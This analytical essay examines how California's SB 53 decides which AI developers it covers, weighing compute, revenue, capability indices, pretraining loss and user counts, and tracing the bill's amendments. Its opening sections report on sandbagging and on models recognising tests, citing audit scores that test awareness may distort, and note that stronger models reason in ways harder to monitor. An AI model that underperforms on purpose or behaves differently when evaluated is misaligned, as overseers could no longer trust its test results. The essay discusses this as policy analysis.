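If a high score on a risk evaluation brings legal duties, developers have a reason to score low. They could do so without lying, by testing a weaker configuration, stopping the testing early, or training the model to refuse the kind of question the test contains. A model trained to refuse may still have the ability, which someone could use after training the refusals away. When a test measures something customers want, such as coding, the prospect of lost sales discourages developers from scoring badly on purpose. But customers don't buy models for their scores on questions about pathogens, so a low score on those tests wouldn't reduce sales.

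A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on tests "sandbagging", whether the developer or the model is responsible.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the results, as Anthropic's December figures illustrate. The company ran automated audits for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer did not intend) on four models that had gone through the same round of post-training. The scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心. The models built on stronger pre-training behaved better, but Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was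 being evaluated, and its good score may partly reflect that. The audits tested conduct rather than dangerous abilities, and they don't show that any model held back. Still, the possible effect of test awareness is a reason a regulator would hesitate to exempt a developer from its duties because of one low score.

### Whose standards a law could borrow

Company frameworks were the first source of standards the working group had in mind. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Koessler and colleagues note that the companies could define those thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Two companies can therefore keep the same promise with thresholds that nobody can compare. A law that adopted each company's own threshold would let companies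 decide whether it covered them, as New York's hiring law did with employers.

A public body could instead choose one test for everyone. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, suggests that California is not ready to do this. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the working group's report. In November 2026, the Carnegie report still listed stronger evaluation and assessment among California's needs. It also describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies. Because that evidence does not exist yet, it can hardly be used to decide which developers the law covers.

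### Capability indices

One way to reduce the weight of any single test is to combine many, as Ho and colleagues did for their scale. Epoch AI publishes an index built on the same principle, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic calculates an internal version. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

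expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Because all the capabilities and difficulties are estimated together, two models can have index values even if they never took the same test, and one leaked or badly written benchmark distorts the results less.

The same formula shows where an index becomes fragile. Turned around, it gives

a(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score))

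Moving from 98% to 99% on a benchmark raises the right-hand side by 0.70, nearly eighteen times the 0.04 increase from moving from 50% to 51%. When models get almost everything right, a few faulty answer keys can therefore noticeably shift their capability estimates. Whoever runs an index has to keep choosing harder tests to add to it.

The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because statistical assumptions determine the size of the steps. This is a serious objection to using the index to measure the speed of AI progress, but a legal threshold only needs to rank models correctly. The essay's other objection, which applies better to a legal threshold, is that benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their day, so a quirk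 common to the tests can look like a change in ability.

If a legislature wrote an index value into a statute and froze the list of tests, the tests would saturate. If it let the index's managers update the list, a private research group would in effect decide which companies the law covers. A high value would also show general ability rather than a particular danger. A specialised biology model might score low even if it were dangerous, while a very capable model would score high even if its developer had removed its knowledge of pathogens. The index would therefore be better suited to replacing compute as a first filter than to replacing tests of specific dangers.

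### Pretraining loss as a measure

A second candidate goes back to the loss that scaling laws describe. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using it to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from training them to predict a very large body of data, and that the quality of the prediction is therefore the thing to track. For a test text of N tokens, if the model gave probability p to each token that actually came next,

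loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's figures come from text in its own codebase, which it kept out of training. On this text, GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.14 and 2.08.

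Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He expects new transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. His proposal is meant to slow development, but a law could also use perplexity to decide which developers it covers. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, is less prone to saturation than ordinary benchmarks, and may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before the later stages of training, earlier than they could run a capability test.

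Loss also accounts for the efficiency gains that make a fixed compute threshold go out of date. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the operations, its compute total falls but its loss stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but for this reason thinks it is much better than compute alone.

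Any fixed value might still soon be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line to OpenAI's published results and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the later rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. But OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement.

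### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. He thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards it for good results. The table illustrates this with OpenAI's models, listing their loss beside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports them.

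| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A threshold at 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279 on Anthropic's measure, but their index scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A low loss could therefore be a good reason for a legislature to cover a model, but a high loss would be a poor reason to exempt it.

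Kaplan's second objection is that developers could very easily make their loss look worse. They could change how training winds down, add other goals to the prediction task, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. These changes need not harm the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. Making a model look weak on a broad capability index is harder, since the developer has to either sell a worse model or misreport its results. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the problem with loss using a deliberately silly example: a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and it would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development.

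His third objection is that if a limit stopped developers from improving pre-training, they would probably put smaller models through heavier reinforcement learning instead. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of just one can teach a model bad behaviour. Kaplan offers the audit scores for Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable as preliminary evidence that better pre-training makes later alignment easier. But he concedes that stronger pre-trained models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

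Not all of these objections are as strong when the question is which developers a law covers. A company has a strong reason to game its loss or change its training methods if it faces a ban on further pre-training, but much less reason if it only has to publish a safety policy. Ignoring reinforcement learning is a problem in both cases. Compute thresholds have the same fault, since o3 would also look ordinary if a regulator counted only pre-training compute.

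Average loss per token also cannot be compared directly between companies whose software splits text differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 225. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 350, the averages are 0.90 and 0.64 per token, although neither model is better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised this problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference.

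The choice of text is harder to settle. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A legal threshold would need a common text that no developer had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret and run every model on it. An official can't calculate the loss from published information or by using a chatbot, because that requires the probability the pre-trained model assigns to each token.

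Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, these measures would describe a model better than the number of operations used to train it. But they would require an inspector with access to the developer's systems, and the law would still need a simpler rule for deciding which developers to inspect.

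### Counting users

Reach is the easiest alternative to explain, and California already uses it in another AI law. The California AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which Newsom signed in the same month he vetoed SB 1047, covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than one million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. These providers must offer a free tool for detecting images, video and audio made by their systems, and must mark such content as AI-generated. Bommasani and colleagues mention the law for its watermarking requirement. The legislature later delayed the law's start from January to August 2026.

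A user threshold suits that law. An image generator with tens of millions of users can damage public trust in photographs far more than one with a few hundred, so the number of users roughly tracks the potential harm. The threshold also exempts small developers without a revenue test.

SB 942 does not specify whether "monthly visitors or users" means people worldwide or only Californians, or whether one busy month is enough. The EU's Digital Services Act does specify users in the EU. A person who visits on a phone and a laptop may be counted twice. If a model powers other companies' products, one business customer may serve millions of people whom the developer never sees. And as companies deploy large teams of AI agents, a single user can account for more activity than a thousand people asking simple questions.

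These questions have workable answers for a developer that runs its own service. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot count all the model's users, because anyone can copy the files, run them on private machines and pass them on without telling the developer. Sites that host models could report downloads and how many modified versions people have posted. But downloads are a poor measure of users, since an automated system may fetch the same files every day for one programmer, while a single download may supply an app with a million customers. Cloud companies that run open models for others could report their number of customers or tokens processed, which would be closer to actual use but would still miss private machines.

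California has begun to place some duties on hosts. Starting in January 2027, AB 853, the 2025 law that delayed SB 942, bars sites that offer generative AI systems for download from knowingly providing ones that fail to add the required marks to their output. This rule depends on what the systems do, so applying it doesn't require counting users. Requiring hosts to report downloads would be a modest step, but it would give regulators only a rough idea of which open models are spreading.

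A threshold based on the kind of use tends to regulate a model's buyer, unless the developer sold the model for that use. An agency that buys a model to help decide parole, for example, knows the use better than the developer does. Incident reports could help the state learn which uses cause harm. The working group proposes combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, but warns that even mandatory systems, such as those for reactions to vaccines, can suffer from low compliance. A model may therefore have few reports because it is safe or because its users don't report incidents.

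Reach is a poor guide to the risk of the catastrophes that frontier AI laws mainly address, even when officials measure it well, because a single competent attacker is enough to cause one. A model may also have no outside users. Anthropic's December figures include three models that it had not released, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Kaplan confirms that the model with the lowest loss on the chart, which is the November one, is the most capable that the company has deployed internally. Anthropic's staff can use it, perhaps to help build its successor, but it would have no public users to count under a rule like SB 942's.

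## How did SB 53 arrive at compute plus $500 million in revenue?

In early July 2025, SB 53's only threshold for deciding which developers it covered was 10^26 training operations. By the time the legislature passed the bill that September, it also had a revenue threshold. By then, both the bill's sponsors and the trade associations opposing it had quoted the working group's report to support their positions. SB 53 does not use test scores or user numbers to decide which developers it covers.

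### The July versions

Wiener's 2025 bill originally protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Three weeks after the working group's final report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He credited the working group's recommendations for the new provisions in a press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

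The bill's 8 July text applied to any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out that this version had no dollar threshold, unlike Wiener's vetoed bill. If a developer had one model above the compute threshold, the bill also covered its smaller foundation models, and the developer's safety plan had to explain which of them it excluded because they posed no material risk of catastrophe. From 2027, the Attorney General could have changed the definition of "large developer" by regulation, but not to add developers that were poorly funded or far behind the frontier.

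Eight days later, the bill came before the Assembly's privacy committee. The staff analysis for that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists amendments that Wiener had agreed to make. One added a second condition to the definition of a large developer, which was gross revenue of more than $100 million in the previous calendar year. Another specified that the compute total included fine-tuning and other later modifications as well as the original training run.

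The committee's staff gave two reasons for the revenue condition. First, it was meant to address the working group's concerns about compute thresholds, and the staff quoted the group's view that these work best as an initial filter. Second, it was meant to avoid placing undue burdens on smaller start-ups. The staff took the $100 million figure from the transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

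Only the second reason holds up. The working group was concerned that training compute is a poor guide to risk, and revenue is a worse one, so requiring both does not make the law better at finding dangerous models. The committee also left out half of Anthropic's test, the alternative based on research or capital spending. A lab with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales could have met Anthropic's test, but the committee's amendment excluded such a lab from the bill.

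The revenue threshold may not have been needed to spare start-ups in 2025. The bill's sponsors had told the committee that a threshold of 10^26 operations would impose no burden on smaller companies, because only firms spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more trained models on that scale. The 8 July text included a similar legislative finding, which the final law omits. If the sponsors were right, the compute threshold already exempted start-ups in 2025. The revenue threshold would do more to spare them later, as cheaper computing lets smaller firms reach 10^26 operations.

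In one passage, the July analysis also mistakenly describes large developers as those with access to 10^26 operations *per second*, confusing a total with a speed. Reaching that speed would take about 100 billion H100 chips running at their rated speed. The bill correctly referred to the total number of operations used to train a model.

### The September changes

The bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee with amendments on 29 August. According to a floor analysis of the version dated 2 September (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025), the revenue threshold was $500 million and the Attorney General could still redefine "large developer". The fivefold increase in the threshold therefore came slightly before the other changes to the bill's coverage, which appeared in the version of 5 September.

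That version introduced the terms now in the law. It limited most duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a covered developer no longer had to account for its smaller ones. It replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. It also created two tiers, with basic duties for every developer of a frontier model and further duties for those above the revenue threshold.

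| Change | Where it first appears | Who asked for it, as far as the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations alone | Text of 8 July | Wiener, whose 2024 bill had used the same figure |
| Revenue above $100 million as well | Committee amendments of 16 July | The privacy committee, with Wiener's agreement and Anthropic's figure |
| Revenue threshold raised to $500 million | Text of 2 September | No named person or organisation |
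| Smaller foundation models dropped | Text of 5 September | Trade associations had made a related complaint in July |
| Attorney General's power removed | Text of 5 September | Trade associations had objected to the power in July |
| Basic duties for frontier developers below the revenue threshold | Text of 5 September | The governor's administration and others negotiated the package, according to a sponsor |

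The bill returned to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 11 September because the amendments were so extensive. The committee's new analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the higher revenue threshold, the removal of smaller models and the loss of the Attorney General's power among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". It does not match each change to an opponent.

Two of the changes plausibly match objections in the opponents' July letters. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations had complained that the bill treated foundation models and frontier models as much the same, and that it made developers justify leaving a model out of their safety plans. They had also objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was subject to the law, and suggested that yearly review by a legislative committee might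 work better. The Department of Technology's advisory role differs from that proposal but also leaves the decision with the legislature.

The increase to $500 million is harder to explain. None of the opposition letters reproduced in the committee's analyses asks for it. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the bill should look at the risk of the model and not at the size of the developer. Another opponent, the Chamber of Progress, attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which SB 53 did not have. (SB 1047 had one.)

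The increase from $100 million to $500 million also did not help the best-known AI companies, because it matters only to frontier developers with revenue between those amounts. Google's and Meta's revenues are far higher. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was within the range, but the law took effect in January 2026, so the first year that counted was 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was also far above $500 million.

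The $500 million threshold may have come from the governor's staff. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI bill, so Wiener had good reason to settle the terms with them in advance. In CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener says he worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration" before the floor amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the last round of amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Neither said who proposed the $500 million figure.

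Reporters did not find out either. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the discussions involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener talked with TechNet, a technology trade association. When the newspaper asked why the amendments were made and who was involved in individual edits, a spokesperson said the office could not answer.

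At the September hearing, Wiener defended the two tiers by saying that he did not want start-ups to have the same obligations as "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI". The committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked about malicious developers with less than $500 million in revenue, who would be "under the radar". Wiener answered that smaller developers would still have some obligations, and that someone can always ignore a law. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, thought the whistleblower protections partly addressed the problem, since employees could report dangers that their company would not disclose.

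For developers with very little revenue, the September version was stricter than the one before it. A lab that had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and took in $20 million a year would have had every duty in the bill under the text of 8 July. The committee's amendments a week later removed all of that lab's duties, and the September version gave it a basic set. The committee approved that version by 12 votes to 1, the Assembly passed it on 12 September by 57 to 7, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

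### What counts towards each threshold

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), builds its coverage from three definitions.

A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning:

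9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The result is a frontier model, although neither stage would have been enough alone.

The statute does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, to train a larger model from which the new one is distilled, or to run experiments and failed attempts. It lists what the total "shall include", so a court could decide that the list is incomplete. But a distilled model is usually a new model rather than a modification of the larger one, so the natural reading leaves the larger model's compute out of the smaller model's total.

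A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Because intended compute counts, a developer can know from its training plan that the law will apply, so the definition does well on the working group's test of determination time. The definition has no end date, so a company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer even if it never trains another.

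A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through other companies. A frontier developer with no sales is therefore large if it belongs to a conglomerate with $10 billion in revenue. The revenue of an investor with a small stake and no control does not count. The statute does not define control, which could matter for a lab whose main investor has unusual voting rights or a say in its decisions.

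The revenue definition counts revenue from any line of business. The affiliate rule does not extend to compute. If one company in a group used 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and a sister company used 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, neither would meet the compute threshold on its own under a literal reading. A court might treat the two as acting together, but the text has no such provision.

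### Which duties fall on whom

Most of the law's duties concern "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

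| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | None required | Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", review it yearly, and explain material changes within 30 days |
| Release of a frontier model | Publish basic facts, such as its intended uses, languages and restrictions | Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
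| Use inside the company | No regular report | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk assessments, by default every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report to the same office within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No additional duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
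| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate, and tell safety staff their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel for reports |
| Civil penalty | None in the law's penalty section | Up to $1 million per violation |

The gap between the tiers is wider than the rest of the table suggests, because the penalty section in the last row applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must report a serious incident, but if it doesn't, the Attorney General cannot seek a civil penalty under that section. Its employees have a stronger remedy if it retaliates against them, because the whistleblower provisions let them go to court whatever the developer's revenue.

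Some duties apply to the company as a whole, and others concern a particular model. A single model can make a company a frontier developer, and its revenue then determines its tier. Protecting whistleblowers, running an internal reporting channel and maintaining a framework are continuing duties that don't depend on a new release. A transparency report is due only when the company releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. Incident reports also concern particular frontier models, but the company must make them whether or not it has released the model.

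The framework falls somewhere between the two. It has to describe how the company governs itself, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised company-wide concerns like these when they argued for regulating companies. But the framework has to cover only the company's frontier models, so a large developer can train a highly capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations and leave it out. The July bill would have required the developer to explain the omission.

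The whistleblower provisions are the main exception. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model, so a safety employee at a frontier developer can report a danger from a model below 10^26. Wiener told the September hearing that these protections applied to smaller models too, but that is true only at companies that are already frontier developers. An employee at a company with no frontier model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protections also leave out contractors, whom the earlier version had included.

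### Five cases

The figures below are invented to show how the definitions work together.

| Developer | Compute used | Previous year's revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab over both lines | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Large frontier developer, with all the duties |
| Well-funded lab with few sales | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | Frontier developer, with the basic duties |
| Rich company with smaller models | At most 9 × 10^25 per model | $100 billion | Outside the law |
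| Retailer with no frontier model | None near the line | $80 billion | Outside the law |
| Firm that fine-tunes another's frontier model | 10^22 of its own | $1 billion | Outside the law |

For a lab above both the compute and revenue thresholds, duties begin when it starts the training run, not when it releases the model. If only its own staff use the model, the lab does not have to publish a release report, but it must still send summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use to the state. If its revenue later falls to $400 million, it moves to the lower tier the following January.

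Because SB 53 measures a developer's size by revenue rather than spending, a lab with $5 billion in the bank and a model as capable as its larger rivals' needs no published safety plan if its revenue does not exceed $500 million. It also has no duty to send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. If it has no product to release, it publishes no transparency report either. The state might hear about the model only if a serious incident occurred or an employee came forward. This gap is much larger than a lighter paperwork burden for start-ups would suggest, and it would arise at labs that keep their best models to themselves.

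The rich company is not covered because SB 53's revenue test applies only to developers that have passed the compute threshold. That threshold also applies to each model separately, so five unrelated models of 9 × 10^25 operations each are not frontier models, even though they total 4.5 × 10^26. If the company then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations to improve one of them, that model's total rises to 1.05 × 10^26. The company would go from having no duties to having all of them, because its revenue is already far above $500 million.

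The retailer falls outside the law for the same reason, which answers the working group's objection about huge firms from other industries. Its $80 billion in sales would count only if it trained a frontier model.

The last firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adapts it with 10^22 more. The adapted model's total is 2.0001 × 10^26, so it may well count as a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this firm has used only one ten-thousandth of the threshold. The better reading is that the firm has no duties. SB 1047 set a lower compute threshold for fine-tuning, so SB 53 covers fewer of the people who build on others' models.

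It also leaves a gap, because a model could count as a frontier model without any company counting as its frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and an unrelated company improves it with another 5 × 10^25. Together they have used 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but neither has used enough on its own to be a frontier developer.

The trade associations were more worried that the original developer might have to answer for what others did to its model. In September they asked for an explicit statement that the original developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified the model. The final text has no such statement, but it counts only the modifications that "the developer" makes and requires reports from a developer about "its" frontier models. This wording helps the original developer but does not settle who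 must report an incident involving a modified copy.

### How much of this came from the working group?

The report's influence is clearest in the part of SB 53 about future changes to the definitions. Anyone proposing an update must consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how complex that judgement is, and whether outsiders can check it. These factors closely match the working group's tests of determination time, measurability and external verifiability, and the sponsors told the July hearing that they had taken them from the report. The factors affect how the state will judge future thresholds more than how the legislature chose the present ones.

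The committee's staff also cited the report when they proposed the revenue threshold. They used the working group's doubts about compute as a reason to add a second measure, but the working group had not recommended revenue. The staff took that measure from Anthropic.

The report had much less visible influence on the compute threshold. Wiener had used 10^26 in SB 1047 before the working group existed, and he told the September hearing that the limit was consistent with that bill. The working group discussed 10^26 as an example but never recommended it. SB 53's use of compute as a first step resembles the report's advice, but Wiener would probably have used the same number without the report.

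The combination fits the working group's rule that a threshold should match its purpose. According to its findings, the law is meant to track the most advanced AI systems while sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier". Compute is a reasonable measure for the first aim, and revenue is a reasonable way to identify small companies. The working group accepted that revenue could be used to protect start-ups. Applying the revenue test only to developers that meet the compute threshold also excludes companies such as a large retailer that hasn't trained a frontier model.

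But the revenue threshold benefits more companies than that finding describes. A small company behind the frontier usually has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the compute threshold already exempts it. The companies that benefit from the revenue threshold have all trained, or begun to train, what the law calls a frontier model. The argument for giving them lighter requirements has to be that they have fewer resources, which revenue measures poorly.

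Revenue is also one of the usual company measures that the working group warned against. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association quoted that warning in September, including its example of DeepSeek. The warning did apply to SB 53's revenue threshold, but their letter described the bill as though it did not cover frontier models from companies below $500 million, when the new version gave those companies basic duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

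SB 53 departs from the report most by leaving evaluated risk and impact out of the test for which developers it covers. Large frontier developers must describe the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, but they set those thresholds themselves, and crossing one does not change a developer's legal status. Safety results do not affect coverage on either side of the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Given the working group's doubts about existing evaluations, the legislature had some reason not to make coverage depend on them.

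The legislature had less reason to omit any other way to bring developers under the law. Both committee analyses reproduce the report's passage on the EU's scientific panel and its alerts, but SB 53 has no equivalent. The legislature instead included a finding that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law. The July version of the bill would at least have required the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal if officials identified such a danger.

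Critics of the September amendments attributed them more to industry pressure than to the working group. The San Francisco Public Press described intense lobbying by large AI companies and suggested that a similar New York bill might have withstood the pressure better. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted the higher revenue threshold and criticised the removal of the independent audits that the July amendments would have required from 2030. It argued that without the audits, enforcement relied more on trust than on verification.

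The record supports part of this account. The committee attributed the narrowing to opponents' concerns, and Wiener's office confirmed that he had talked with one of their main trade associations. Those opponents had objected in writing to the Attorney General's power to change the definition without another vote in the legislature, and the amendments removed that power. But Wiener's allies also took part in the negotiations, and the same amendments gave duties to low-revenue labs that the previous version had exempted entirely. The largest companies gained nothing directly from the $500 million figure. They gained more from the removal of the audits and of the Attorney General's power.

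## Which models and companies has the 10^26 line caught, and which has it missed?

Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, its compute threshold seems to have worked better for identifying companies than models. The law almost certainly covers the large American developers. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

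This result can be judged against the aims in the statute's provision on updating its definitions. "Frontier model" is meant to apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies. The California Department of Technology reproduced the provision when it asked for public comments.

### The companies

SB 53 does not require developers to register, so the clearest sign that a company accepts the law's heavier duties is a published framework, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of covered companies at about five to eight and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. xAI is probably covered too. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used more than 4 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, its early 2025 model, and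 SpaceX's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold because SpaceX now owns xAI.

A company that hasn't published a framework may be below the compute threshold, have too little revenue for the heavier duties, or be breaking the law, and the missing framework alone doesn't show which. Wright and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they looked for New York employers' bias audits. Frontier developers with low revenue are especially hard to find, because they don't have to publish a framework.

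Brookings also states, wrongly, that no current model meets the compute threshold, which it describes as "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already come within a factor of three of 10^26 in July 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the largest training runs had probably passed the line. The claim also conflicts with Brookings' own list of companies, because the law would cover nobody if no company had trained a model that met the threshold or was training one that would.

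### How many models are above each line

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were above 10^25 operations, the EU's line. Two forecasts from that spring suggested the numbers would climb quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 foundation models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90% confidence intervals). Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

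Epoch AI's 80% intervals are narrower in scope. They reflect uncertainty about how much computing a dollar will buy, how long training runs will last and how developers will divide their compute among models. Its scenarios differ in their other assumptions, so the interval around any one scenario understates the full uncertainty.

Epoch AI also expects its projections to miss more models as a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier. It tracks models that meet its notability criteria, and a model well below the leaders is less likely to meet them or to have public documentation. Such counts could also include models that are actually below the threshold, because many of the compute figures behind them are outsiders' estimates and may be too high.

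Epoch AI concluded that a law based on a compute threshold would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. This is less of a problem for SB 53 than it sounds, because most of the law's duties fall on companies, and a few companies train many of the largest models. A developer with eight frontier models needs only one framework, but it must publish a report for each new model it releases.

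### Anthropic's disclosure

The forecasters worried that a fixed line would cover too many models, but Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs raises the worry that it would cover too few. Kaplan published the disclosure in the same article that argued against using loss as a limit, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, discussed it publicly that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's remarks, outsiders had generally overestimated the computing behind Claude. McCandlish said that disclosing this put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, since the leading labs usually keep their totals secret, but that the subject had become too important for Anthropic to stay silent.

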